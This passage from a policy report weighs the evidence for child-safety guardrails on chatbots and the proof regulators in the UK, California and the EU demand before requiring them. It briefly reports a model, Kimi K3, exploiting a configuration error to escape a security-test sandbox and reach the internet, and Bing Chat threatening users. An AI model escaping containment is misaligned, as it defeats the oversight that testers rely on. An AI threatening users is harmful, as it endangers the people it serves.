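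People who can intervene directly may make more difference. Common Sense Media's *Some AI Mental Health Apps Are Actively Harmful for Teens* found that two apps used in schools, Alongside and Sonar, did better in simulated crises than Wysa, a popular therapy app. Human staff oversaw the AI in both school apps but not in Wysa. Three apps are too few to show that the staff caused the better results, because the school apps also differed from Wysa in their software and in how children came to use them.

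### Children's exposure after the UK's new duties

The UK's Online Safety Act began requiring online services to protect children from harmful content in July 2025. Ofcom, which must report on such content at least every three years, published its first assessment, *Report on content harmful to children* (2026), in October 2026. It found no significant change over the first nine months in the share of UK children who encountered harmful content online, according to EconoTimes' *Ofcom Finds No Significant Change in UK Children's Exposure to Harmful Content* (2026).

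This population-wide comparison over time measures the third link in the chain. Its advantage over a company's own figures is that it still includes children who switch apps. Its main weakness is that it has no control group, because the duties applied across the whole country at once. Exposure might have stayed level because the duties had no effect, or because they offset a rise that would otherwise have happened.

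A result of "no significant change" is also compatible with a small real change. Suppose researchers surveyed 2,000 children before the duties began and another 2,000 afterwards, and 60% of the first group had seen harmful content. That share would have to fall by about three percentage points for the difference to be statistically significant. A real fall of two points could mean that many thousands fewer children saw harmful content, but the survey would probably not detect it.

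Press coverage overstated the finding. The headline of William (2026), *Online safety laws has so far not helped protect children in UK*, presents unchanged exposure as a failure to protect, and the article refers to the number of children "suffering harm". But harm might have fallen even though the share of children who saw at least one harmful post stayed the same, for example if platforms had stopped recommending self-harm videos to the most vulnerable children.

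Ofcom's finding covers online services in general, chiefly the social media, video and search services where children come across other people's content. A chatbot writes a new reply for each user and has different guardrails, so a fall or rise in dangerous chatbot replies might barely affect the total. Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026) shows that children have taken up chatbots faster than adults, two-thirds of whom use them, and that some children and adults use them for companionship. As children spend more of their time in private conversations with chatbots, a measure built around posts and videos will miss more of what they see.

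Ireland, which has its own online safety rules, had a similar result. Casey (2026) reports in *New rules have failed to lower amount of harmful online content* that CyberSafeKids, an Irish children's charity, found no fall in the harmful content that children encounter. The charity also recorded "explosive growth" in children's use of generative AI. Because exposure stayed level in both countries, Ofcom's result is less likely to be a fluke, but neither result shows which guardrails the platforms adopted or whether any particular one worked.

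### Warning messages and age restrictions

Warning messages have some of the best field evidence of any guardrail, although it comes from pornography sites rather than chatbots. The Australian criminologist Jeremy Prichard and colleagues built a website that carried an advertisement for "barely legal" pornography, which is lawful but features adults who look very young. They randomly assigned men who clicked on the advertisement to see a warning or go straight to the entry page. Men who saw a warning were less likely to try to enter. Because the assignment was random, it is reasonable to attribute the difference to the warning, but the researchers couldn't track whether the men who turned back looked elsewhere.

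A larger test ran on Pornhub's UK site in 2022 and 2023. Anyone whose search suggested an interest in child abuse material saw a warning and a simple chatbot that offered a confidential helpline. Researchers at the University of Tasmania found that in most sessions with a warning, the user made no further search of that kind, and that such searches fell during the trial. Everyone who made such a search got the warning, so there was no comparison group, and the fall could have had other causes, including offenders moving to other sites.

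These trials support Thorn's advice that AI companies should warn users who seem to be looking for abuse material. They do not show that the 1.7 million warnings Civitai reported changed anyone's behaviour. Civitai could test this by randomly varying the wording and comparing how many users in each group try again. The trials also offer little guidance on what to say to a distressed teenager, because a warning about illegality works by making people afraid of being caught, and someone who needs help should not be treated that way.

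There is better evidence on how age restrictions change where people go online than on whether they make people safer. Several US states require pornography sites to verify users' ages. Lang, Listyg and colleagues compared search activity in those states with a weighted mix of states without such laws. Three months after the laws passed, searches had fallen by 51% for the largest site that complied and risen by 48.1% for the largest site that did not. Searches for virtual private networks, which can hide a user's location, had risen by 23.6%.

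The figures count searches rather than visits and include adults as well as children, so they don't measure how much pornography children saw. But they show why the effect on one company's service is a poor measure of a restriction, since a regulator that looked only at the site that complied would have judged the restriction a great success.

By mid-January 2026, about a month after Australia's age limit for social media took effect, platforms had removed or restricted around 4.7 million accounts, according to eSafety. This shows that the companies acted, but it doesn't measure how many children opened new accounts, used a parent's account or moved to a service outside the ban. It also doesn't directly measure the limit's effect on sleep, bullying or self-harm. Answering those questions requires following the same children for years, preferably alongside similar children in a country without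 the limit.

No field trial yet seems to link a chatbot guardrail to fewer injuries. The trials of warnings come closest in design, but they measured what people clicked on, not whether children suffered less abuse.

### What incident counts can and can't show

People sometimes fill this gap by counting things that have gone wrong. Stanford University's AI Index, an annual survey of the field, reported 233 AI incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025. Its figures come from the AI Incident Database, a public collection that relies heavily on news reports. The 55% rise is much too large to be random variation between two similar years, but we can't tell from the count what changed.

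More people used AI in 2025, and they used it for more things, so incidents per user could have fallen, as in the earlier example of complaints to a company. The database also includes only incidents that somebody reports, and journalists were paying more attention to AI, so a case that would have gone unnoticed in 2023 might have become a news story in 2025.

Incidents also differ widely in size. One entry might describe a single fake image, and another a service that produced thousands. Many involve systems unrelated to chatbots, such as driverless cars, or tools made for fraud that never had guardrails. The records also leave out incidents that guardrails prevented, so they can't be used to measure how often guardrails succeed.

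Organisations that keep incident lists differ in what they count as an incident. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a separate monitor that uses AI to summarise and label events. One entry, OECD's *Chinese AI Model Kimi K3 Escapes UK Cybersecurity Sandbox* (2026), describes how Kimi K3 used a configuration error during a security test to reach the internet from an environment that should have been sealed. The entry lists no direct harm. It is a useful warning sign, but counting it together with deaths and frauds would make the total harder to interpret.

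Incident records are far more useful individually than as yearly totals, because an investigator can check whether the product had a guardrail, whether it triggered, and what happened next. If ten families reported that a crisis detector had missed the same slang, the company would know what to fix. Even a fall in the yearly total to 200 incidents, by contrast, wouldn't show that guardrails had started to work.

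### Which guardrails have the best evidence?

The ratings below reflect how well studies have separated a guardrail's effect from other explanations, and how far along the chain those studies reached. They do not rank the guardrails by effectiveness, and a weak rating often means nobody has run a good test.

| Guardrail | Best evidence so far | Furthest link tested | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
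| Training models to respond safely in a crisis | Large gains in simulated conversations by Transluce and in clinicians' ratings for OpenAI | Product behaviour | Moderate; the strongest for any chatbot guardrail |
| Warnings to people seeking abuse material | A randomised trial and a large test on a pornography site | Users' behaviour | Moderate on pornography sites; untested in image generators |
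| Training-data filtering | Lasting effect on biology knowledge in *Deep Ignorance*; small and uncertain effect on hacking in Moonshot's test | Component | Moderate for specific knowledge; weak for general skills |
| Input and output classifiers | Tests with known error rates, including large gaps between languages found by Sabadin and colleagues | Component | Moderate on accuracy; weak on whether users meet less harm |
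| Crisis referral | Near-universal in the scripts of Nepal and colleagues; often missing in tests by the Youth AI Safety Institute | Product behaviour | Moderate that chatbots offer help when danger is plain; weak that users accept it |
| Human oversight | Better crisis handling in two school apps tested by Common Sense Media | Product behaviour | Weak but promising |
| Safety summaries | Internal tests by OpenAI, without starting rates | Product behaviour | Weak |
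| Parental alerts | No alerts from new accounts in tests by the Youth AI Safety Institute, which OpenAI disputes | Product behaviour | Weak, and mostly unfavourable |
| Age prediction | A reported 12% of minors classed as adults; test accounts that never switched to teenage settings | Component | Weak |
| Age restrictions | Search data that show people moving to other sites; counts of closed accounts | Use of services, an indirect sign of exposure | Moderate that users move elsewhere; weak that children are safer |

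## How much evidence should be required before a guardrail is adopted?

No chatbot guardrail has strong evidence behind it yet, but companies and governments still have to decide which ones to use. Their evidence threshold is the amount and kind of proof they demand before adopting one. People put up with guardrails that do nothing if the threshold is too low, and go without ones that would have worked if it is too high.

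### Three demands for proof

A call for "more evidence" can mean three things. A legislator might want proof that romantic role-play on the homework chatbot harms teenagers before passing any law about it. A regulator might accept that the harm is real but want proof that a particular guardrail, such as an age check, reduces it before making companies adopt the guardrail. Or the law might require the company to prove that role-play is safe for teenagers before offering it to them.

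| Demand | Who has to supply the proof | What happens until they do |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of harm before regulating | People who want a rule, such as campaigners and injured families | There is no rule |
| Proof of effectiveness before requiring a guardrail | The regulator, or whoever proposes the guardrail | The product stays on the market without it |
| Proof of safety before releasing a product | The company | The product stays off the market |

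Because good evidence is scarce, whether a guardrail is adopted often depends on who has to supply the evidence. Evidence that meets one requirement also doesn't necessarily meet the others. For example, a government can have overwhelming evidence that fake nudes hurt children but none that a particular detector reduces the number of these images.

The third demand is familiar from medicines and aircraft. The 5Rights Foundation (2024), the children's charity behind the *Children & AI Design Code*, told the UK regulator Ofcom that most other sectors assess and reduce a product's risks before introducing it. Assessing and reducing risks is a milder requirement than proving safety, and more realistic for a general chatbot, which has too many uses for anyone to prove them all safe.

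### Should regulators wait for proof of harm?

The debate over AI laws has mostly been about the first demand. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an AI safety bill and said that the state's approach must rest on "empirical evidence and science". The same year, the Stanford researcher Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors wrote that if governments pursue "highly committal policy", the risks it addresses "should meet a high evidentiary standard". By "highly committal" they presumably meant expensive or hard to reverse.

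*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes both statements and argues that too high a standard makes the missing evidence harder to get. Companies hold much of it and choose what to release. After Bing Chat threatened some users in February 2023, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on what went wrong. Researchers also tend to study what is easy to measure. With the homework chatbot, dangerous replies are much easier to count than the effects of confiding in it for a term.

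Casper and colleagues also point to industries that used calls for proof to delay regulation. In 1965 a cancer doctor told the US Congress to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". In 1990 Fred Singer, an opponent of climate action, argued that the science was too uncertain to justify drastic measures. S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco who had helped run its campaign of delay, later called the demand for scientific proof "a formula for inaction and delay".

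This history shows that people can demand evidence in bad faith, but it doesn't show that everyone who does so is stalling. By 1965 there was strong evidence that smoking causes cancer, and the industry was disputing it, whereas the evidence on most chatbot guardrails is thin. The comparison with tobacco fits best where a company has relevant data and won't publish it. Casper and colleagues also report that five of the 17 people who wrote the 2024 article, including a vice president of AI research at Meta, had industry ties that it did not list. The article should have disclosed those ties, although they don't make its argument wrong.

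Their main proposal depends on a distinction between two kinds of rule. Substantive rules limit what developers can do with their systems, and process rules limit how they go about it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, and a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. Casper and colleagues accept that poor evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone a substantive rule. For process rules they draw the opposite conclusion, because these rules produce the evidence that is missing. They list 15 goals for governments:

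- Institutions: set up a public institute to study AI risks, and make developers register their most advanced models.
- Documents about the model: make developers record its intended uses, the computing power behind it, their security measures and how they would shut it down.
- Documents about risk: require internal assessments, independent assessments, plans to reduce risks, and reports on what happens after release.
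- Scrutiny: publish these documents with sensitive details removed, let courts compare a company's documents with its competitors', protect whistleblowers, and require reports of serious incidents.
- Labels: mark AI-generated content.

Companies currently have a reason not to write dangers down, because lawyers warn them that an engineer's email about a design fault could help someone sue. If the law requires a written risk assessment, a company can no longer protect itself by avoiding one.

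Casper and colleagues describe the burden of process rules as light, and say that large developers have already promised to do much of what the rules require. That is fair for OpenAI or Google, but an independent assessment could be a serious expense for the small firm behind the homework chatbot. Most of the goals apply only to developers of the most advanced models, which spares small firms but also leaves out many companion apps, the products that did worst in the tests by Liao and colleagues. Some process rules also raise privacy concerns, since monitoring a chatbot after release can mean reading private conversations.

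### Where the two sides agree

Bommasani's group set out a fuller position in July 2025, and it was much closer to its critics' position than the 2024 quotation suggests. The group acknowledged the tobacco and fossil-fuel history and said that governments should not remain inactive while evidence is missing. It wanted governments to encourage testing before release, make large developers disclose more about their safety practices, collect reports of harm, and protect outside researchers who test models in good faith from legal action. Each of these measures has a counterpart in the 15 goals or would serve the same purpose.

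The group also favoured agreeing in advance on how to respond to a given finding. People who disagree about whether a danger will appear can still agree on what to do if it does. For example, a government and a chatbot company could agree now that if more than a set share of test accounts belonging to 13-year-olds get adult settings, the company must switch off role-play for everyone until it fixes the fault.

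Bommasani's group puts more weight on marginal risk, the risk that AI adds to what existing technology already poses. If a student can find the same self-harm instructions through a search engine, removing them from a chatbot may achieve less than it seems to. This argument doesn't apply to emotional dependence, because search engines don't imitate a friend as chatbots can.

Casper and colleagues want legal duties now, while Bommasani's group would rely partly on incentives, at least for testing before release. They disagree most about dangers that nobody has yet observed, such as AI-assisted biological attacks. They disagree much less about chatbots and image generators, because Bommasani's group accepted that AI already causes harm through scams, sexual images of children and fake sexual images of adults. The demand for evidence that these harms occur has largely been met, and the harder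 question is how much proof a regulator needs that a guardrail works.

### Ofcom's threshold

The best-documented dispute over how much evidence to require is in the UK. Under the Online Safety Act, Ofcom writes codes of practice for search engines and for services where users share content. A company that adopts every applicable measure in the codes counts as having met the corresponding legal duties, an arrangement called a safe harbour. It can use other measures instead if it records how they meet the duties. A company that follows the codes can therefore ignore any guardrail that Ofcom left out.

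Ofcom's *Our approach to developing Codes measures*, published with the first codes in December 2024, describes five factors that Ofcom weighs before recommending a measure:

1. How common and serious the harm is.
2. How well the measure works against it.
3. What the measure costs, directly and indirectly.
4. How it affects privacy and free expression.
5. Any other risks it brings, such as users learning to ignore frequent warnings.

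Ofcom gives no formula for combining these factors and says it could rarely put numbers on the benefits. It also points out that evidence of a risk doesn't always come with evidence of how to reduce it.

The main criticism came earlier, while the codes were in draft, in the Online Safety Act Network's *Full response to Ofcom’s consultation on protecting people from illegal harms online* (February 2024). The Network, which brings together more than 60 civil society organisations and campaigners, argued that Ofcom had chosen its evidence threshold and that the Act did not impose it. The Act tells Ofcom to consider accuracy, effectiveness and bias when it recommends automated detection, but it sets no general standard of proof. The Network added that a lack of evidence for a measure doesn't show that the measure fails. The Molly Rose Foundation, a suicide prevention charity, compared Ofcom's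 standard to "beyond reasonable doubt", the test for a criminal conviction.

The Network also argued that the threshold protects the status quo. At a webinar in January 2024, an Ofcom official said some voluntary principles would go further than the codes "for quite a while", because it was easier to recommend a voluntary principle than to meet "the bar of evidence". Baroness Kidron, who founded the 5Rights Foundation, made a similar complaint about Ofcom's draft children's code. According to Tech Policy Press' *Ofcom’s new consultation documents demonstrate the limits of social media regulation*, she said requiring an existing evidence base gives companies no reason to try new approaches to safety.

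This criticism is largely right. Evidence about a guardrail usually exists only after some company has tried it, and companies mostly try guardrails that suit their business. If no company is willing to stop sending teenagers late-night notifications, nobody will have data on the effects of stopping. Ofcom acknowledges that some of its measures take what certain companies already do and make it the standard for the rest. These measures benefit users of the worst services but require little change from the best ones. The best services might even drop protections that the codes don't mention, although Ofcom points out that they are free to do more than the codes require.

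Ofcom denies that it required too much evidence. It says that it applied the threshold required by the Act and by the general principles of public law, and that some of its measures rest on limited or indirect evidence and on "logic-based rationales". The Molly Rose Foundation's comparison with a criminal court therefore goes too far, because no criminal court would convict on that basis. Ofcom also argued that waiting for a more ambitious set of measures would have delayed the protections it could already justify. In the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee's *The work of Ofcom* (2026), Ofcom's chair, Sir Ian Cheshire, gave another reason for starting early, which is that companies' responses can't be measured against a code until one exists.

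A more serious fault is that Ofcom doesn't say how much evidence is enough. If it accepts one measure on logic and rejects another for lack of data, outsiders need to know why. Part of the reason seems to be how much a measure restricts rights, since Ofcom says the problem is most acute for measures that involve surveillance, banning users or automated detection. That would be a sensible reason to ask for more proof, but Ofcom should state it as a rule.

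### Could companies fill the gaps themselves?

To get around the lack of evidence, the Online Safety Act Network proposed requiring every company to find and adopt proportionate measures against the risks in its own risk assessment, whether or not Ofcom had listed those measures. Companies often know more than the regulator. The Network cites 2019 emails, disclosed in a US lawsuit, in which Meta employees admitted that Instagram's safeguards against suicide and self-harm content were inadequate. A general duty would make companies act on such knowledge, and their attempts would give Ofcom evidence for later codes.

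Ofcom rejected the idea, saying that it couldn't assess a measure's impact without knowing what compliance would involve, and that the Act requires measures to be clear and detailed. SCL's *Ofcom’s Proactive Technology Measures* also argues, on rights grounds, that duties to monitor content must be precise enough for people to know the legal consequences in advance. A company facing a vague duty and a large fine would probably remove too much content. Ofcom instead strengthened its governance rules, so that companies have formal lines of accountability, reporting and audit for the risks that remain after they follow the codes. These rules create a record of known problems but don't clearly require anyone to fix them.

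The dispute has continued in evidence to a House of Lords inquiry, recorded in the Communications and Digital Committee's *The Online Safety Act* (2026). In November 2026 Sir Jeremy Wright, who was the minister responsible when the government first proposed the law, said that the Act "allows for more action than the regulator is prepared to take". Lorna Woods, a law professor who helped devise the approach behind the Act and advises the Network, said that Ofcom had concentrated on measures the Act specifically mentions.

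Two weeks later, another guardrail failed to meet Ofcom's threshold. *UK leaves client-side scanning out of new child safety rules* (Martin, 2026) reports that Ofcom dropped a plan to make platforms detect fraud automatically, because it had "a high degree of confidence" only in tools that detect child abuse images. Nobody doubts that online fraud does harm, so the plan failed only on the second demand. *Updates to Ofcom's Online Safety Codes of Practice* (Murray, 2026) reports that Ofcom plans to consult in spring 2027 on using automated detection against more harms. That will be almost two years after it first proposed the fraud measure. A trial on a few platforms during that time could have shown how often the tools are wrong.

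The law sets the evidence threshold for the most intrusive measure, scanning private messages. Ofcom can order a company to scan them for child abuse material only with a tool accredited against the government's accuracy standards. Those standards took effect in September 2026, nearly three years after the Act passed, and by mid-November Ofcom had not announced any accredited tool. A strict test makes sense for software that reads private messages. But MLex's *UK regulator sets out standards for online child abuse, terrorism detection tools* (2026) reports that Ofcom favoured accreditation through audits and rejected mandatory independent testing, which may leave much of the testing to the companies that make the tools.

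### What a trial is worth

Testing a guardrail in a trial can be better than either requiring it for everyone or doing without it, but these disputes often overlook that option. Suppose a guardrail imposes a burden of 40 units a year, counting money, wrongly blocked questions and lost privacy. If it works, it prevents 60 units of harm a year, but there is a 50% chance that it does nothing.

Adopting the guardrail for everyone would produce an average net loss of 10 a year (0.5 × 60 − 40), so a regulator who could only adopt it for everyone or reject it would reject it. Half the time, though, the regulator would be rejecting a guardrail with a net benefit of 20 a year.

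A one-year trial on a tenth of users costs 4 and averts an average of 3 in harm, for a net loss of 1. If the guardrail works, the company extends it to everyone, for a gain of 20 in each later year. If it doesn't, the company drops it and loses nothing more. The expected gain is therefore 10 in each later year.

Real trials sometimes give the wrong result. If this one detects a working guardrail 80% of the time and wrongly passes a useless one 5% of the time, the expected gain in each later year falls to 0.5 × 0.8 × 20 − 0.5 × 0.05 × 40, or 7.

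| Decision | Expected result over five years |
|---|---|
| Reject the guardrail | 0 |
| Adopt it for everyone and never check | −50 |
| Run a perfect trial, then decide | −1 + 4 × 10 = 39 |
| Run a trial that makes mistakes, then decide | −1 + 4 × 7 = 27 |

The best choice changes when the harm is more serious. If a working guardrail would avert harm worth 600 a year, adopting it for everyone brings an average gain of 260 a year, even with a 50% chance that it fails. A trial on a tenth of users brings only 26 in its first year, which is 234 less. The trial would avoid a loss of 40 a year if the guardrail proved useless, which is worth 20 a year on average because that happens half the time. At that rate, it would take nearly 12 years to make up for the delay. The company should adopt the guardrail at once and test it afterwards, for example by comparing two versions.

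This works only if the company can easily drop the guardrail later. An age check that collects passport data is harder to undo. Ending the check won't recover data that has already leaked, so it is better to try it on a tenth of users before extending it to everyone.

### A graded rule

It follows that no single threshold suits every guardrail. Four things should move it:

- **Severity.** The graver the harm, the more it costs to wait, so less proof should be enough.
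- **Reversibility.** Harm that nobody can repair is a reason to act sooner. A guardrail that nobody can undo is a reason to ask for more proof.
- **Cost to rights.** Human-rights law requires a restriction to be capable of achieving its aim, so an intrusive guardrail needs evidence that it works even when the harm is grave.
- **Ease of testing.** If a good test takes a month, there is little excuse for skipping it. If a test would need millions of people, as it would for suicide, demanding one means never acting, and the regulator should accept evidence of safer replies or lower exposure.

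Applied to chatbots and image generators, the rule might look like this:

| Case | Example | Proof needed first | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap, easy to undo, little effect on rights | Break reminders | A good reason to expect a benefit | Review after a year |
| Grave harm, small cost to rights | Blocking self-harm instructions | Tests of the detector and of the whole product, including harmless questions | Immediate adoption, with a comparison of versions and a review after six months |
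| Moderate harm, doubtful benefit, easy to test | Limits on a chatbot's friendly persona | A trial on some users | Adopt or drop on a date set in advance |
| High cost to rights | Identity checks for every adult | A trial showing less exposure to harm than a gentler alternative achieves | The rule expires unless new evidence supports it |
| A release that nobody can recall | An open-weight image model | The developer's evidence that the safeguards survive retraining | Outside checks before release |

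The last row uses the third demand, proof of safety before release, because a failure could not be corrected afterwards. The others allow provisional adoption, in which a company or regulator introduces a guardrail on limited evidence and sets a date for reviewing it. To make the review meaningful, the regulator should decide at the start what to measure, who will supply the data and which result would end the rule.

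Ofcom has asked for something similar in enforcement. To get an interim court order against a service, it must show that the service is probably breaking its duties, which in practice takes about as much evidence as a full order. *Online Safety Act* (Griffiths, 2026), a letter from Ofcom's head of online safety to the House of Lords committee, suggests that reasonable suspicion could be enough when the matter is urgent and the public faces serious harm. The suggestion concerns proof that a company broke the rules, but it rests on the same reasoning, that a temporary measure against a serious harm needs less proof than a permanent one.

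### Objections to the graded rule

Somebody has to decide which row a guardrail belongs in, and companies will argue for the row that requires least of them. Ofcom's codes already have this problem. Ofcom expects more of services that carry a medium or high risk of at least two kinds of illegal harm, and one respondent warned that companies would play down their risks to stay out of that group. Campaigners have the opposite incentive, since almost any restriction can be presented as a defence against grave harm to children. Publishing the reasons for each rating would help, but the ratings would still depend on judgement.

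Numbers such as "an even chance" are also often guesses. They are least reliable for rare disasters, which a small trial will almost certainly miss. Casper and colleagues cite the space shuttle Challenger, which flew successfully nine times before it broke apart in 1986. By the method used earlier for clean test results, nine successes are compatible with a failure rate as high as 28%. A regulator can't wait for such harms to show up in the data, so it has to rely on an argument about how the system could fail.

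Supporters of the precautionary principle would say that the rule still demands too much proof. The Online Safety Act Network cites a version of the principle written for the British government. It applies when there is good reason to expect harm but too much uncertainty to assess the risk with confidence, and it favours letting the activity continue with precautions over banning it. On this view, a trial on a tenth of users leaves the other nine-tenths unprotected while the company keeps earning money from them. The objection is strong when the guardrail is harmless, but weaker when the guardrail might itself do harm, as an identity database or an abrupt refusal could, because there is then reason to be cautious about adopting it as well as about waiting.

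Small burdens from individual guardrails can also add up. If a company adopts ten guardrails on slight evidence and each independently blocks 1% of legitimate questions, together they block 1 − 0.99^10, or nearly 10%. Reviews should therefore cover the whole set, and Ofcom says it considers the cumulative effect of its measures.

Regulators may also be too slow for provisional rules. Ofcom proposed its latest measures in June 2025, and they should take effect in February 2027 if Parliament doesn't object. A chatbot company may replace its model several times in those 20 months. Putting the review date and the pass mark into the original rule would avoid repeating the process, although companies would have to plan for a rule that might disappear.

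The hardest problem is what to do if the evidence is still missing at the review date. If the rule lapses automatically, a company that dislikes it has a reason to delay the study. But if the rule continues automatically, the regulator has little reason to finish the study, and a temporary restriction on people's rights can become permanent. One solution is to decide based on who caused the delay. The rule would lapse if the company handed over the agreed data but the regulator failed to analyse it, and would stay in force if the company withheld the data.

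## What does the law now require, and what proof does it ask for?

A law can require a chatbot company to follow a process, such as assessing risks before release, or to provide a particular guardrail, such as referral to a crisis line. It can also require a result, such as keeping dangerous replies below a stated rate. A company can prove that it followed a process by producing a document, and can prove that it has a guardrail by demonstrating it. Proving a result requires a kind of testing that few companies have done.

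California, the European Union, the UK and Australia have laws that apply to at least some chatbots. Most require processes and guardrails but don't require any particular result.

### California's first chatbot laws

Senate Bill 243, which took effect on 1 January 2026, covers companion chatbots. It defines these as systems that give human-like replies and can meet a person's social needs over repeated conversations, with exceptions for products such as customer service bots. Because the definition depends on what a system can do, the homework chatbot could count even if the company advertises it only for help with math.

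The company must have a protocol to stop the chatbot producing content about suicide and self-harm, refer users in crisis to a helpline, and publish details of the protocol. The *California tech legislation roundup* from EPIC, a US privacy group, lists further duties that apply if the company knows a user is a minor. The company must then disclose that the user is talking to AI, suggest a break every three hours, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit content. A company can avoid knowing that a user is a minor by never asking about age.

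From July 2027, companies must also tell the state how many crisis referrals they made in the past year. Like other counts of detected harm, that number will be hard to interpret.

Senate Bill 53 took effect on the same day and addresses much larger disasters. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework, summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a model, and report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The state can seek up to $1 million per violation. EPIC calls the law a pared-down version of the bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024.

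SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A chatbot that harms teenagers one at a time doesn't meet that definition, so the homework company will learn little from the documents SB 53 requires about how the underlying model responds to a student in crisis.

### Adam's Law

Newsom signed Senate Bill 1119, known as Adam's Law, on 10 September 2026. Most of its duties begin on 1 July 2027, according to the final text on a bill-tracking site (GovBuddy's *SB 1119*, 2026). The law protects everyone under 18 and is the most detailed of those compared here.

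To deal with companies that avoid knowing users' ages, the law requires a company either to determine age or to give every user most of the children's protections. Companies determine age mainly from a bracket that the user's operating system or app store supplies, and this reveals much less about the user than a passport scan would.

Before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot, the company must assess the risks to children and take measures that "reasonably mitigate" them. It must also adopt a long list of guardrails. Four of them are default settings that only a parent can change:

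- The chatbot doesn't use past conversations in new ones.
- It sends no push notifications.
- A single session lasts at most an hour.
- A child can chat for at most two hours a day across all the company's companion chatbots.

The limit on memory has an exception for information needed to keep the child safe, so a system like OpenAI's safety summaries could probably continue. Teenagers aged 16 and 17 can also return to an old conversation, as long as the company doesn't use it to build a lasting profile of them.

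If the company finds a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm, it must alert a parent whose account is linked to the child's, give the child a direct connection to a crisis line, or do both. The alert is not an option if it could put the child in serious danger. The crisis line would suit a student whose distress comes from arguments at home.

The company must also take "reasonable measures" to prevent 14 kinds of behaviour by the chatbot. These include expressing romantic interest in a child, claiming to be conscious, discouraging breaks and encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support. Some are hard to test. For example, the law forbids flattery that is "disproportionate to the context", and reviewers will often disagree about what is disproportionate, as OpenAI's clinicians did about which replies to people in distress were acceptable.

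The start dates seem to leave a gap in the protections for children. SB 1119 deletes SB 243's extra duties towards known minors. That deletion has no start date of its own, so it should take effect on 1 January 2027, but the replacement duties begin six months later. Unless another law fills the gap, from January to June a company could stop reminding children to take breaks. It would still have the general duty to have a suicide protocol.

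### What the California evidence will show

The risk assessment must summarise the results of any tests for each kind of harm and explain the methods. A company that used only public benchmarks has to justify that choice. This rule is sensible because Kaur found that benchmark prompts resemble one another far more than they resemble real questions.

But SB 1119 doesn't set a numerical threshold for compliance. Suppose the homework company finds that 3% of replies to simulated teenagers in crisis are dangerous. It could retrain the model, reduce the rate to 2%, record both figures and argue that it had reasonably mitigated the risk, but a prosecutor could disagree.

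The law's clearest requirement to test a result applies to the safety features. By January 2028, and every two years after that, companies must check with representative groups of children and parents that people can find and use them. This would show whether a parent can find the time limit, but not whether the limit helps a child. The law doesn't require a trial of the one-hour and two-hour limits or set a date for reviewing them.

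An existing chatbot needs its first independent audit by 1 January 2029 and another every two years. It also needs one before any major update that the company's own assessment rates as riskier for children. The auditor describes the company's policies, whether the company follows them, and the tests used to check whether its protections work. Ramos reports that a companion law, described in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), creates a state registry of AI auditors.

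Companies with revenue below $500 million don't need an audit until 2032. That probably exempts many companion apps, which did worst in the tests by Liao and colleagues. The public will see only a high-level summary of each audit. California's attorney general can request the full report for a good reason, but must keep it confidential.

Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. Families can sue for actual harm if a company failed to adopt the required guardrails, but not if it only skipped the risk assessment. If the company knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of conversations with the chatbot, it must keep the relevant records for at least three years, which should make it easier for families to bring a complaint.

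### Why the EU calls ChatGPT a search engine

On 31 August 2026 the European Commission classed ChatGPT as a "very large online search engine" under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online services. The DSA applies its strictest rules to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. ChatGPT's search function has 159.1 million, according to *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026).

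The DSA defines a search engine as a service that lets people search, in principle, all websites. In its announcement, reprinted as *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* (2026), the Commission reasons that ChatGPT is a "hybrid service" that qualifies because it can answer requests by searching the web. The other possible label was "online platform", which fits services such as Reddit that spread users' posts to the public. A Commission source quoted in Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform* said the conclusion would have been different if ChatGPT were part of a social network, as Grok is.

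Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, points to an advantage of this choice. Platforms have some legal protection from liability for what their users upload, and calling ChatGPT a platform might have implied that its replies were somebody else's content. The platform label alone wouldn't have protected OpenAI, because the DSA's hosting exemption covers only information that users provide. But the search-engine label makes it harder to argue that the replies are somebody else's content.

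However, the DSA may not cover the conversations that worry parents most. If the 15-year-old asks ChatGPT to find a counsellor nearby, it searches the web and the DSA clearly applies. If they write "I could disappear and nobody would notice", ChatGPT may reply without searching. Stan cites a Politico report that such conversations could fall largely outside the designation. Vermeulen and Lemoine are more hopeful because the decision doesn't appear to separate ChatGPT's functions, and because OpenAI must assess risks from "related systems", which could include the chat function.

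### What OpenAI has to assess

The stricter duties begin in January 2027. OpenAI must assess risks including illegal content and effects on minors, mental well-being and fundamental rights. The European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) requires this assessment at least once a year, and before OpenAI launches any function likely to have a critical impact on those risks. OpenAI must also reduce the risks it finds, pay for independent audits and give approved researchers access to data. The European Commission can fine it up to 6% of its global annual revenue.

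It isn't clear when a new model counts as a new function. The law firm Slaughter and May notes in *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* (2026) that generative AI changes faster than older online services and that companies have little guidance. If OpenAI could treat a replacement model as a routine update, it might change the model several times between assessments. California's rule is clearer because it requires a new assessment for any update that materially changes how a chatbot works or performs.

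The DSA requires measures against these risks to be "effective", which seems to require results. But when Liberties and EPD, two European groups that campaign for civil liberties and democracy, reviewed risk reports by the first designated services, they criticised the lack of data on whether the measures worked. ChatGPT's first report could lack the same data unless the Commission says what it expects.

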